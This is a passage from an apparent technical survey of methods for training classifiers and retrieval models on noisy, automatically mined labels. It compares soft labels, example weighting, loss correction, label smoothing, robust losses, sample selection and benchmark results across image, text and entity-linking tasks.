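The last two rows use the same teacher's labels, so they are fairly direct evidence that weighting helps. The gain is also large on the ranking task, where weighting added almost as much as replacing the human labels with the teacher's. The teacher's uncertainty is probably more useful than a miner's confidence because it depends on human-checked examples.

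But the student has already learned from the keyword labels. A low weight makes the training step small, so the student stays close to what it learned from them. This is sensible if those labels are decent. In a toy problem, Dehghani and colleagues found that a high β helped when there were very few clean examples, and a low β helped when the automatic labels were extremely poor. On both real tasks, β = 1 worked best of the five values tried.

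Newer methods learn the weights during training. The program makes a trial update on a batch of noisy examples and checks how each example's weight would affect the loss on the clean set. For a small update, this effect depends on the gradients from the noisy example and the clean set. If the two point in similar directions, the example helps and its weight goes up; if they point in opposite directions, its weight goes down.

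*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026) used 1,000 clean images in this way. On CIFAR-10, learning a single weight per image raised average accuracy at 20% and 50% noise from 89.7% to 92.1%. (The full method scores the given label and the prediction separately, for reasons discussed in a later section.) Training takes about 1.3 times as long as for the baseline. At 90% noise, the full method's weights fell to their minimum and learning stalled.

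*LiLAW* (2025) learns only a few parameters instead of a separate weight for every example. These parameters control how an example's weight depends on the probability the model gives to the observed label and on its highest probability for any class.

Learned weights can also stop suppressing wrong labels as training continues. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that in very wide networks the weights of correctly labelled examples first rise to 1 and those of wrongly labelled examples fall to 0, where they stay until the model fits the clean set. The clean set's gradient is then close to zero, so small approximation errors start to move the weights, and wrong labels can regain influence. The proof assumes two well-separated classes. In a test on handwritten digits, the weights of wrongly labelled examples drifted up from zero, but only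 slightly and slowly.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss a 2022 result by Zhai and colleagues, who found that weights that stay above zero may not improve on plain training in large networks. This fits the earlier experiments with class weights.

### The whole procedure

Methods differ in the details, but a full version of the scheme has eight steps.

1. **Warm up.** Train on the mined labels with equal weights until the model has learned the shared patterns, and stop before it memorises individual errors. Albert and colleagues used 30 of 200 epochs for CIFAR-100 but only one for the small web images.

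2. **Score.** Give every link a confidence, from the miner, the model or a mixture fitted to the losses. Check a sample by hand in each confidence range. If the confident links contain more errors, don't use this score for weighting.

3. **Soften.** Replace the hard label with a calibrated confidence, or blend the label with the model's prediction. Albert and colleagues keep labels that look clean and replace suspicious ones with the average prediction for two randomly altered versions of the image.

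4. **Sharpen.** Do this only if the target is too flat, for instance because it averages predictions that rely on different evidence. Leave a calibrated target alone.

5. **Weight.** Choose a threshold, a smooth function, a mixture probability or a learned weight. Take care not to count the same doubt twice. When the model's match probability is 0.5, a soft target of 0.9 gives a gradient of −0.4 and a target of 0.6 gives −0.1. The ratio is 4 to 1, the same as for hard labels weighted by 2c − 1. Adding those weights to the soft targets makes it 16 to 1, which comes close to dropping the uncertain links. Weighting by c makes it 6 to 1.

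6. **Train.** Multiply each link's loss by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. Without this division, a batch of doubtful links also produces a smaller update. That may be desirable, but it can stall training if nearly all the weights are low, as Mao and colleagues found at 90% noise.

7. **Refresh the labels.** Use the improved model to recompute the scores, targets and weights, then train again. Keep the original mined labels, so that a bad correction is reversible. Xu and colleagues ran only one or two rounds and returned to expert labels in each, to limit confirmation bias.

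8. **Stop.** Measure accuracy on clean links that played no part in training or in setting the weights, and keep the version that does best. Don't go by the loss on the mined labels, which memorisation also lowers.

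## How do soft labels compare with other defences against wrong labels?

Most leading methods on the standard image benchmarks use soft labels, but they also use second networks, altered copies of each image and other techniques, so soft labels account for only part of their success. Older, simpler defences correct the loss or remove suspicious examples, and some of them work better than soft labels when the engineer knows what kind of mistakes the labels contain.

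### Correcting the loss with flip probabilities

In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) use the transition matrix T in two ways to handle class-conditional noise. Tᵢⱼ is the chance that an example of class i gets label j.

Forward correction converts the model's prediction about the true class into a prediction about the label:

predicted probability of label j = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ qᵢ

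Training then compares this prediction with the label by cross-entropy. In the earlier example, the matcher labels 30% of managing directors as "founder", and one ambiguous wording describes a founder 40% of the time but is labelled "founder" 58% of the time. Forward correction turns a prediction of 0.4 into 0.58, which matches the labels, so training settles at the true 0.4. Ordinary training would settle at 0.58 and choose the wrong class.

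Backward correction changes the losses instead. It takes the list of losses for all the possible labels and multiplies it by the inverse of T:

corrected losses = T⁻¹ × ordinary losses

With this matcher, a "founder" label keeps its ordinary loss. A "managing director" label gets 1.43 times the loss for "managing director" minus 0.43 times the loss for "founder". The matcher labels a real managing director "founder" 30% of the time and "managing director" 70% of the time, so the "founder" terms cancel on average, leaving the same loss as with clean labels. Patrini and colleagues prove this for any invertible matrix. For forward correction, they prove only that the best classifier is the same as with clean labels.

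Knowing the matrix can help even when most of a class's labels are wrong. In one CIFAR-10 test, Patrini and colleagues relabelled 60% of trucks as automobiles and 60% of deer as horses, and made similar changes to a few other classes. Plain training reached 53.6% accuracy, while forward correction with the true matrix reached 87.6%, not far below the result with clean labels. The correction can work because automobiles are always labelled "automobile" and trucks only 60% of the time, so the label frequencies still distinguish the two.

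Forward correction could also fix the cluster in the running example that averaging got wrong, in which 62% of 2,600 similar non-matches are labelled "match". If hand checks show that 35% of all non-matches in the training data carry that label, the 62% corresponds to a match probability of about 0.41, and the model correctly predicts "no match". The noise isn't really class-conditional here, because these pairs are mislabelled more often than other non-matches. If more than about 67% of their labels were wrong, the correction would be too weak to fix the prediction.

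The main difficulty is estimating the matrix. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find an example that the network places in that class with very high probability, and use its predicted probabilities as that class's row of T. This requires an unmistakable example of every class and a network that predicts the label frequencies accurately. On film reviews with 40% of one class and 5% of the other mislabelled, forward correction with the estimated matrix raised accuracy from 71.4% to 84.2%, close to the 84.7% reached with the true matrix. On CIFAR-100 with 60% of labels wrong, the true matrix gave 68.4% but the estimated one gave only 15.9%, slightly worse than plain training.

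### Positive and negative label smoothing

Uniform label smoothing needs only a smoothing rate ε, not a matrix. Its main assumption is that a less confident model will do less damage when its labels are wrong.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, show that loss correction does the opposite under symmetric noise. With two classes and 20% of labels wrong, backward correction gives the labelled class a target of 1.33 and the other class −0.33. This is label smoothing with a negative rate:

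ε = −2e / (1 − 2e)

where e is the error probability, so here ε is −0.67. Negative probabilities look absurd, but they make sense as an average. In a group of similar matches, 80% have a target of 1.33 for "match" and 20% have −0.33, and the average is exactly 1. The noise has already smoothed the group's labels from 1 to 0.8, and a negative rate undoes this. Ordinary smoothing with ε = 0.1 would lower the average further, to 0.77.

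The equivalence is exact for backward correction. For forward correction, it means only that both losses have the same best classifier given unlimited data.

Some smoothing may be useful even with clean labels. If the best smoothing rate for clean labels is r, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the best rate under Wei and colleagues' formula is (r − 2e)/(1 − 2e). This is positive if e is below r/2 and negative if it is above. With r = 0.1, for example, the formula gives a positive rate only when fewer than 5% of labels are wrong. The experimental results are less clear-cut. The table gives test accuracy for the best positive and best negative rates tried.

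| Dataset and noise | No smoothing | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 85.1% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% between similar classes | 88.3% | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 38.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% |

Negative smoothing was clearly better than positive smoothing under heavy symmetric noise. The two were equal at 20% noise, and positive smoothing was slightly better when the errors fell between similar classes. The comparison is slightly biased towards negative smoothing because Wei and colleagues tried six negative rates and only three positive ones.

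A negative rate is also risky for rare inputs. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) proves that loss correction usually helps with inputs that have many near-copies in the data, but has a substantial chance of doing harm when there are few. Suppose three similar non-matches each have a 20% chance of being mislabelled. At least two of the three labels will be wrong about 10% of the time. If two are wrong, "match" has a share of 0.67. Loss correction raises this to 0.78, while positive smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it to 0.63. With fifteen similar non-matches, a majority of the labels would be wrong only about 0.4% of the time, so correction would nearly always move the share in the right direction.

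Memorisation makes this worse. The proof for backward correction assumes that the model's predictions don't depend on which particular labels are wrong, and Liu points out that this assumption fails once a network has memorised those labels. With a target of 1.33, prediction minus target is still −0.33 when the model is completely certain of a label, so training keeps pushing the model towards that label even if it is wrong. Wei and colleagues found that starting with ordinary training and switching to a negative smoothing rate later helped.

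### Losses that limit the pull of bad fits

Robust losses reduce the influence of examples whose labels the model finds very unlikely. One of them, generalised cross-entropy, replaces the usual −log q with

(1 − qᵃ) / a

where q is the probability of the labelled class and a is between 0 and 1. As a approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at a = 1 it is simply 1 − q. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by qᵃ. In effect, the loss weights every example by the model's own confidence in its label.

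The next table compares the gradients on the labelled class's score, with two classes, a = 0.7 and a symmetric error rate of 20%.

| Model's probability for the label | Cross-entropy | Backward correction | Forward correction | Generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −1.23 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.83 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Forward correction is almost the same as the robust loss, even though it has the same ideal classifier as backward correction. Backward correction gives the most influence to the labels that fit worst, many of which are wrong. This may be part of why forward correction usually did better in the experiments by Patrini and colleagues, who suspected numerical problems from inverting the matrix or from the changed shape of the loss.

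Under symmetric noise, some robust losses don't need the noise rate. With a = 1, unlike with ordinary cross-entropy, the losses for all K possible labels add up to K − 1 whatever the model predicts. Symmetric errors therefore only rescale the average loss and add a constant, which leaves the best classifier unchanged as long as the true label is still the most common.

Robust losses also slow learning from correct but difficult examples, because these have a low q too. Sun and colleagues note that such losses tend to underfit and often fail under heavy noise. Robust losses also give no protection once the model assigns a high probability to a wrong label, since at q = 0.9 the pull towards that label is almost as strong as before.

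### Small-loss selection and DivideMix

A stricter rule is to train only on the examples with the smallest losses. The best-known version is Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two networks process the same batch, and each selects the fixed share of examples with the lowest loss. Each network then trains on the other's selection, which makes it less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

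The engineer has to choose what share of each batch to keep, usually from an estimate of the noise rate. If 16% of labels are wrong, Co-teaching would keep 84 examples from every batch of 100. But the number of wrong labels varies by chance between batches, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. A batch with 22 wrong labels would still have at least six after selection. Sun and colleagues criticise the assumption that the noise rate is constant, which is especially doubtful for web data.

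DivideMix, published by Li, Socher and Hoi in 2020, scores the whole dataset instead of one batch at a time. It combines most of the steps from the previous section:

1. Two networks train briefly on all the labels.
2. Before each epoch, a mixture model fitted to each network's losses estimates how likely every label is to be clean. The other network uses these estimates.
3. If a label looks clean, the method blends it with the model's prediction, using the probability of being clean as the label's share, and sharpens the result. If it looks wrong, the method discards it and uses a sharpened average of both networks' predictions for several altered copies of the image.
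4. The networks train on blends of pairs of images and their targets, as in MixMatch.

DivideMix therefore keeps the images that Co-teaching throws away. It needs an extra pass through the data before each epoch, and it is more sensitive to the choice of loss. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that Co-teaching depends only on the order of the losses, whereas rescaling them nonlinearly can change how a mixture model divides the data.

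Both methods assume that wrong labels are harder to fit than right ones. Islam and colleagues report that both methods fail on the same high-noise settings for this reason. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* shows how much the type of noise matters. On CIFAR-100, DivideMix reached 74.2% accuracy with 50% symmetric noise, but only 52.3% when 40% of each class's labels were switched to a single other class. RoLR, a newer method that also blends labels with sharpened predictions, reached 76.1% on the second test, so this weakness isn't inherent to soft labels.

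### Removing suspected errors

Confident learning cleans the dataset before the final training run. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. The model then can't have memorised the labels that it is checking.
2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
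3. Count an example as a likely error if its probability for a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable.
4. Remove the likely errors and train a new model, giving extra weight to classes that lost more examples.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for "match" and 0.8 for "no match". A link labelled "match" with a match probability of 0.15 counts as an error, because its "no match" probability of 0.85 is above the 0.8 threshold. A link labelled "match" with a match probability of 0.4 stays, even though the model prefers "no match", because 0.6 is below the threshold. Separate thresholds help when the model is systematically overconfident about one class. The method assumes class-conditional noise, and its guarantee also requires that the most frequent label within each true class is the correct one.

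Northcutt and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong. The first column gives results when errors could occur between any two classes. The second gives results when 60% of the possible confusions between classes never occurred, so the errors were concentrated in the rest.

| Method | Errors spread out | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60.2% | 57.3% |
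| Bootstrapping | 60.5% | 58.6% |
| Co-teaching | 62.9% | 58.1% |
| Mixup | 76.1% | 59.8% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 76.3% | 58.3% |
| Confident learning | 86.7% | 86.9% |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Symmetric cross-entropy is a robust loss that adds a second term with the label and prediction swapped. Only confident learning handled the concentrated errors well, but the test favoured it because the artificial noise was class-conditional. At 70% noise, no method scored above 42%.

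The method also worked on text. Northcutt and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a million Amazon reviews and estimated that 24% of the reviews had the wrong star rating. Plain training reached 84.4% accuracy after 50 epochs, and removing about a quarter of the reviews raised this to roughly 90%. The gain would be smaller on an ordinary sample, because they deliberately included reviews that their method flagged. Flagged examples also need checking. In a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet images, people found a real problem with 58%, and many of these images fitted several labels.

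### Benchmark results

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the usual CIFAR images with new labels from paid online annotators. CIFAR-10N has three labels per image and CIFAR-100N has one. For CIFAR-10N, the "aggregate" version uses the majority vote, "random 1" uses the first label, and "worst" uses a wrong label whenever at least one annotator gave one. The figures below come from *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, with the noise rate in brackets.

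| Method | Aggregate (9%) | Random 1 (17%) | Worst (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 88.8% | 83.8% | 67.7% | 47.8% |
| Co-teaching | 89.9% | 87.8% | 62.3% | 40.5% |
| DivideMix | 93.2% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 55.2% |
| ANNE (2025) | 96.2% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 66.0% |
| NegScale (2026) | 96.6% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| ANNE with TRACE (2026) | 96.8% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 66.6% |

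ANNE selects clean examples partly by comparing them with their neighbours, and TRACE scores the label and the prediction separately. The top three methods perform almost equally well. Co-teaching helps when up to 17% of labels are wrong but does worse than plain training at 40%, where human errors are apparently harder to spot by their losses than random ones. All the methods do much worse on CIFAR-100N than on CIFAR-10N at the same noise rate.

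Comparing results across papers is risky. Wei and colleagues, citing a public leaderboard, report 77.7% for plain training on the "worst" labels, ten points higher than in this table. The leaderboard may use a different network or report the best epoch rather than the last ones. Compared with that 77.7%, forward correction reached 79.8%, positive smoothing 82.8% and negative smoothing 83.0%.

Clothing1M has a million photographs from shopping websites, sorted into 14 classes such as T-shirt and vest. A program assigned labels based on the surrounding text, and researchers usually put the error rate at about 38%. The dataset also includes 50,000 training images with clean labels. All the results below are for a 50-layer network.

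| Training | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, noisy labels | 68.9% | Patrini and colleagues |
| Backward correction | 69.1% | Patrini and colleagues |
| Forward correction | 69.8% | Patrini and colleagues |
| Best positive smoothing | 73.4% | Wei and colleagues |
| Best negative smoothing | 74.2% | Wei and colleagues |
| DivideMix | 74.8% | *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* |
| DivideMix with TRACE | 77.6% | *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* |
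| Plain, 50,000 clean images only | 75.2% | Patrini and colleagues |
| Forward correction, then the clean images | 80.4% | Patrini and colleagues |

Loss correction gained less than one point here, even though Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix from images with both a clean and a noisy label. The real label errors in this dataset probably depend on more than the class. Training on 50,000 clean images worked slightly better than training on a million noisy ones with DivideMix. An engineer who can have some links checked by hand should probably do that before building a complicated defence.

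WebVision contains images that search engines returned for ImageNet class names, and papers usually test on 50 of the 1,000 classes. Its errors include many open-set examples, and nobody knows the exact noise rate. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, DivideMix reached 77.4% accuracy on WebVision's own test images and 74.7% on ImageNet's. DISC, a later method that selects and corrects labels during training, reached 80.1% and 77.4%, and adding TRACE raised these to 80.4% and 78.3%. These differences are much smaller than those on the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels.

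### How much of the gain comes from the soft labels?

DivideMix beats Co-teaching by 27 points on the "worst" labels. Both use two networks and look for small losses, but DivideMix adds soft targets for the examples that look wrong, altered copies of each image, and blends of pairs of images. The difference must come from these additions. In the test by Northcutt and colleagues, mixup, which only blends pairs and corrects no labels, gained 16 points over plain training when errors were spread out. A good part of DivideMix's advantage could therefore have nothing to do with corrected labels, although mixup gained only 2.5 points when the errors were concentrated.

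Soft labels alone can do very little. Bootstrapping changes only the target, and in experiments by Patrini and colleagues on CIFAR-10 it was rarely more than one percentage point better or worse than plain training. With 60% of labels switched in the affected classes, plain training reached 53.6% accuracy, soft bootstrapping 53.1% and hard bootstrapping 54.7%. The algebra for a fixed blend also predicts little difference.

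Remembering earlier predictions works much better. Early-learning regularisation (ELR) keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each example, and adds a penalty when the current prediction moves away from it. It needs only one network. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues, every method used the same architecture:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric |
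|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 82.7% | 38.3% |
| Bootstrapping | 81.7% | 35.8% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 80.3% | 38.9% |
| Forward correction | 85.0% | 41.6% |
| Positive smoothing | 83.8% | 41.6% |
| Negative smoothing | 84.9% | 46.6% |
| ELR | 91.3% | 60.5% |

The ELR result is the best evidence here that soft targets can produce a large gain without a second network. ELR and bootstrapping both use the model's own predictions, but differ mainly in that ELR's running average preserves what the model learned before it memorised errors. The test used symmetric noise, though, which is the easiest kind for early predictions to correct.

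The earlier results from Albert and colleagues are consistent with this, because most of their gain came from corrected labels. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* contains a more detailed test, which started from RoLR and used CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. The accuracies are averages over the final epochs.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoLR | 74.7% |
| Better score for the given label, in the full design | 75.9% |
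| Prediction also needs high confidence | 76.1% |
| Weight for each example added | 76.2% |

The last step isolates the effect of the weights, which added only 0.1 points. All these versions used soft targets, so the test doesn't measure how much worse hard targets would do. The theory by Takanami and colleagues suggests that they might do only slightly worse under heavy noise.

### Do pretrained models change the ranking?

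Most of these methods date from when researchers trained image networks from scratch. With a strong pretrained model, the choice of defence may matter less. Zhu and colleagues' linear classifier on DINOv2 features reached 95.7% on the "worst" CIFAR-10 labels with no defence, higher than any result for those labels in the benchmark table above.

Pretraining doesn't make every defence safe. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested eight methods on fixed DINOv2 features, using skin-lesion photographs with classes of very unequal size. Co-teaching was competitive at 50.5% with 40% symmetric noise, but fell to 35.1% with 40% asymmetric noise, the worst result of all and significantly below plain training. ELR and a method that selects examples on which models agree also swapped places between the two kinds of noise. A fixed rule for dropping examples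 with large losses is especially dangerous in unbalanced data, because correctly labelled examples of a rare class can have large losses too.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) used a more conventional network and reached a different conclusion about Co-teaching. Co-teaching and DISC had the highest average accuracy across all the noise types. DivideMix was among the best under symmetric noise, but two simpler methods, symmetric cross-entropy and a technique that limits memorisation, did best on real-world errors. The two benchmarks use different images and networks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pretraining. In both, though, the ranking changed with the type of noise, so doing best under symmetric noise is a poor reason to choose a method for mined links.

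## Do soft labels help on links mined from text and the web?

Training methods that use soft labels usually beat plain training on mined links, and their lead tends to grow as the share of wrong links rises. The soft labels themselves probably explain only part of this lead, because most experiments change several things at once. Links also differ from image classes in ways that affect what a soft label should be.

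### Missing links and candidate lists

Several passages may answer the same question, so a link between the question and one passage doesn't rule out the others. This differs from CIFAR-10, where each photograph belongs to one class and the label "cat" rules out the other nine.

MS-COCO, a standard image collection, comes with five captions per photograph. *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching* (2025) describes a later project that used five matching models and human annotators to find other captions that fit. The number of matching captions per photograph rose from 5 to 17.9, so about 72% of the true matches had no link in the original collection. Training that treats a missing link as a non-match mislabels all these pairs.

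A search model usually applies softmax to its scores for a list of passages, so each passage's probability also depends on the others in the list. Suppose a passage that answers the question has a score of 2.2 and every irrelevant passage has a score of 0. The right passage gets a probability of 0.90 if the list contains one irrelevant passage, 0.50 if it contains nine and 0.08 if it contains 99. If two passages answer the question equally well, neither can get more than 0.5.

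These probabilities compare a passage with the rest of its list, whereas a miner's confidence of 0.6 is the chance that one pair is a match. Using 0.6 as the target in a list of 100 would mean giving the other 0.4 to the other 99 passages, which are probably all irrelevant. Training a separate yes-or-no prediction for each pair is safer, as is keeping the softmax and using the miner's confidence as a weight.

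### Search models

Training a search model requires non-matches as well as matches. Random passages are too easy to reject, so engineers often pick passages that the current model ranks high for the question. *RRRA* (2025), which presents a method for reweighting these passages, points out that this raises the risk of picking relevant passages that nobody has linked to the question.

The gradient shows why such false negatives are so harmful. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the linked passage, 0.4 to a relevant passage that was overlooked, and 0.1 to all the irrelevant passages combined. A positive gradient lowers a passage's score.

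| Treatment of the overlooked passage | Linked | Overlooked | Irrelevant, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard non-match | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Target of 0.5, same as the linked passage | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Removed from the list | −0.17 | 0 | +0.17 |

With hard labels, training pushes the overlooked relevant passage down four times as hard as all the irrelevant ones combined. Both alternatives solve this, but they require a way to recognise the overlooked passage. *ARHN* describes one remedy that takes relevance scores from a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the question and passage together, and another that filters out candidates too similar to the linked passage. The method in *RRRA* estimates the probability that each supposed non-match is really a match, and reweights the non-matches accordingly.

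Sharma (2025) tested a different approach, called label weakening, in *Learning to Retrieve with Weakened Labels*. For each question, the linked passage always counts as plausible, and so does any other passage whose predicted relevance is above a high threshold. Training then raises the score of the highest-scoring plausible passage relative to the implausible ones. The method updates the plausible set after each full pass through the data.

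If the link is wrong but the model gives the right passage a much higher probability, both passages count as plausible. The loss uses the right one, so the wrong link has no effect. If the model gives the wrong passage a higher probability, training continues to reinforce it. Also, when the probabilities sum to 1 over the list, a threshold above 0.5 can admit only one extra passage, however many the miner missed.

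Sharma compared label weakening with ten other losses on four datasets. MS MARCO has search queries and passages, LC-QuAD 2.0 and Mintaka have questions whose answers are entries in the database Wikidata, and AIDA has names to match with the right entry. To simulate mining errors, Sharma replaced up to half of the correct answers with similar but wrong ones. The table shows how often the right answer appeared in the top ten for a bi-encoder, which encodes the question and the passage separately. Label relaxation, the most similar alternative, is zero for any prediction that gives the labelled answer at least a set probability.

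| Training | MS MARCO | LC-QuAD | Mintaka | AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no added noise | 88.8% | 91.8% | 51.6% | 22.6% |
| Plain, 50% noise | 15.1% | 79.0% | 46.6% | 18.4% |
| Label smoothing, 50% noise | 63.2% | 77.1% | 48.2% | 19.0% |
| Label relaxation, 50% noise | 81.1% | 79.0% | 40.1% | 17.8% |
| Best of the ten rivals, 50% noise | 81.1% | 89.1% | 49.8% | 20.2% |
| Label weakening, 50% noise | 81.2% | 90.0% | 50.3% | 21.2% |

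Label weakening beat the best alternative by only 0.1 to 1.0 points, but the best alternative was a different loss on each dataset. Label weakening's main strength is that it worked reasonably well on all four datasets. It compared less well with other losses when there were fewer label errors. At 20% noise on MS MARCO, it reached 88.7%, while label relaxation reached 93.0%.

The benefit also depended on the model. E5, a bi-encoder already trained for search, reached about 91% on MS MARCO at 50% noise with label smoothing, relaxation or weakening, compared with 73.3% with plain training. With a cross-encoder, label weakening added only 0.3 to 1.8 points across the datasets at the same noise level.

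Some of the reported numbers look unreliable. For E5 on LC-QuAD, five losses have identical results to three decimal places at every noise level. On AIDA, plain training without added noise has a top-ten rate of 0.226 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.381. (Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third.) With one right answer per query, a top-ten rate of 0.226 limits the mean reciprocal rank to about 0.30, so at least one figure is wrong or comes from a different test. The experiment added only wrong matches, so we can learn little from it about missing matches.

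### Relations between entities in documents

Matching a database to text creates false links, as in the McNamee example. It also misses real links, because the matcher labels a pair "no relation" when the document contains a fact that the database lacks.

Human annotators miss relations too. DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia documents with 96 relation types, averages 19.5 entities per document, which gives annotators roughly 38,000 possible statements to consider for each document. A revised version, Re-DocRED, adds facts they overlooked. One standard model scores 63.5 F1 on DocRED and 74.2 on Re-DocRED. The revision changed both the training and the test labels, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better training labels.

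Tran and Li (2026), in *Syn2DRE*, use two pairs of teachers and students to limit confirmation bias:

1. Two students with different architectures train on documents labelled by database matching, then on documents labelled by people. Each student has a teacher, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's.
2. Each teacher labels more documents several times, with random parts of its network switched off. The average score for a relation determines the label, and the spread of the scores measures the uncertainty.
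3. The method keeps the least uncertain 30% of the relation labels and 10% of the "no relation" labels, and trains each student on its own teacher's selection.
4. At every sixth step, each student also learns from the other teacher's soft labels, but only from those that its own teacher did not select. This part of the loss has a weight of 0.1.

The selection therefore works as a threshold on uncertainty. The two kinds of label have different cut-offs because 97% of entity pairs have no relation.

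On Re-DocRED, the full method reached a test F1 of 79.4. Earlier systems built around the two student architectures, UGDRE and KD-DocRE, reached 78.1 and 76.1. On the original DocRED, its lead over UGDRE was only 0.6 points. It trained in 26 hours rather than 55 and used less than a third as many unlabelled documents as UGDRE.

The exchange of soft labels contributed almost nothing to this result. In the best run, the full method scored 79.50 on the test documents. It scored 79.48 without the exchange and 79.28 without the students' training on their own teachers' labels. Repeated runs vary by about 0.2 points, so even the larger difference is hard to distinguish from chance. The pseudo-labels also helped only a little when human labels were scarce, raising F1 on the development set from 73.6 to 74.3 with 300 human-labelled documents.

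Tran and Li didn't test hard labels in the exchange, so we can't tell from their experiment whether soft labels work better than hard ones. Among the earlier systems, UGDRE used hard pseudo-labels and beat KD-DocRE, which used soft ones, but the two also have different architectures.

### Mismatched images and captions

*PCSR* describes several ways to assign soft labels to suspicious image-caption pairs. One uses a mixture model, and another assumes that similar images should have similar captions.

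*Intra-Modal Neighbors Never Lie* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas. Suppose a photograph of a golden retriever has the caption "a sleeping cat". A mixture model fitted to the losses flags the pair, and the method finds the five most similar images among pairs that a second network classifies as correct with high confidence. These images probably show dogs, so the method combines their caption vectors into one. It compares the result with every caption in the current training batch, and the softmax of the similarities becomes the new target.

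Liu and colleagues randomly shuffled 60% of the image-caption pairs in Flickr30K, a collection of about 31,000 photographs, then tried several replacements for suspicious captions. Each figure below is the average of six recall measures, which cover searches from image to caption and from caption to image.

| What replaces the suspicious caption | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the pair is dropped) | 78.0% |
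| The caption of the most similar image | 79.9% |
| A plain average of similar images' captions | 80.9% |
| A learned combination of those captions | 82.5% |

Combining several captions scored 0.9 to 2.6 points higher than choosing one. Of the caption experiments, this comes closest to comparing soft and hard labels, but it mainly tests whether five neighbours are more reliable than one. Random shuffling favours averaging because the neighbours are unlikely to share the same mistake.

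The advantage was smaller on pairs with natural errors. On 150,000 web images from Conceptual Captions, the full method averaged 63.5%, compared with 62.7% for the best rival. The different replacements were not tested on this dataset. The target also has the candidate-list problem, since its probabilities sum to 1 even if no caption in the batch fits the photograph.

### Web images labelled by search queries

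When a crawler collects images from a search engine, the query can serve as the label. In *Webly Supervised Image Classification with Self-Contained Confidence*, Yang, Feng and colleagues first train a network on these labels. They then combine two losses for each image. The loss on the query label has weight c, the probability the network gives to the query's class, and the loss on the network's own soft prediction has weight 1 − c. The network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so c does not depend on the number of classes.

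Each image effectively has its own λ. The target for the query's class is c × 1 + (1 − c) × c, or c(2 − c). If c is 0.6, the target is 0.84. This is too high if the confidence is calibrated, but it may be about right if the network is underconfident.

The gains over the first stage, which used the hard web labels, were modest. On WebVision, where about 48% of the labels are correct, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.4%, and averaging the predictions for similar images raised it to 75.7%. On a set of food photographs with about 80% correct labels, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.9%, or 85.8% with averaging. Part of each gain may come from the extra training in the second stage. In a smaller test on WebVision, a separate confidence for each image worked better than every constant value tried, so the individual scores seem to matter.

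In that smaller test, using confidences averaged over similar images raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%, even though their calibration error was slightly higher than the original network's (0.249 compared with 0.237). The averaged scores were almost never too high, whereas the original network was often overconfident, so overconfidence in wrong labels apparently harms this method more than underconfidence in correct ones.

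A network's own predictions are less useful when web errors form clusters. In *Webly Supervised Image Classification with Metadata*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that most of WebVision's "drumstick" images show chicken legs or a vegetable instead of the sticks used for drumming. The network confidently assigns many of these wrong images to the class. To find correct images, the researchers compare each image's title and description with a dictionary definition of the class. They then spread labels from the best matches to visually similar images.

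They also tested this on NUS-WIDE, a collection of photographs with user-supplied tags. On average, half the tags are wrong and half the correct ones are missing. Training on the network's own soft predictions raised mean average precision only from 43.9% to 44.0%. Including labels derived from the text raised it to 44.8%. Both versions used soft labels, so the additional gain came from the information in the text.

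Mined translations also contain many near misses, such as sentence pairs that share only part of their meaning. In *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, Meng, Wu and Monz (2024) found that widely used filters were of limited help against them. Their method corrects the targets word by word and relies more on the model's own predictions as training progresses. It improved translation on both simulated errors and real web data.

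### Matching entities across knowledge graphs

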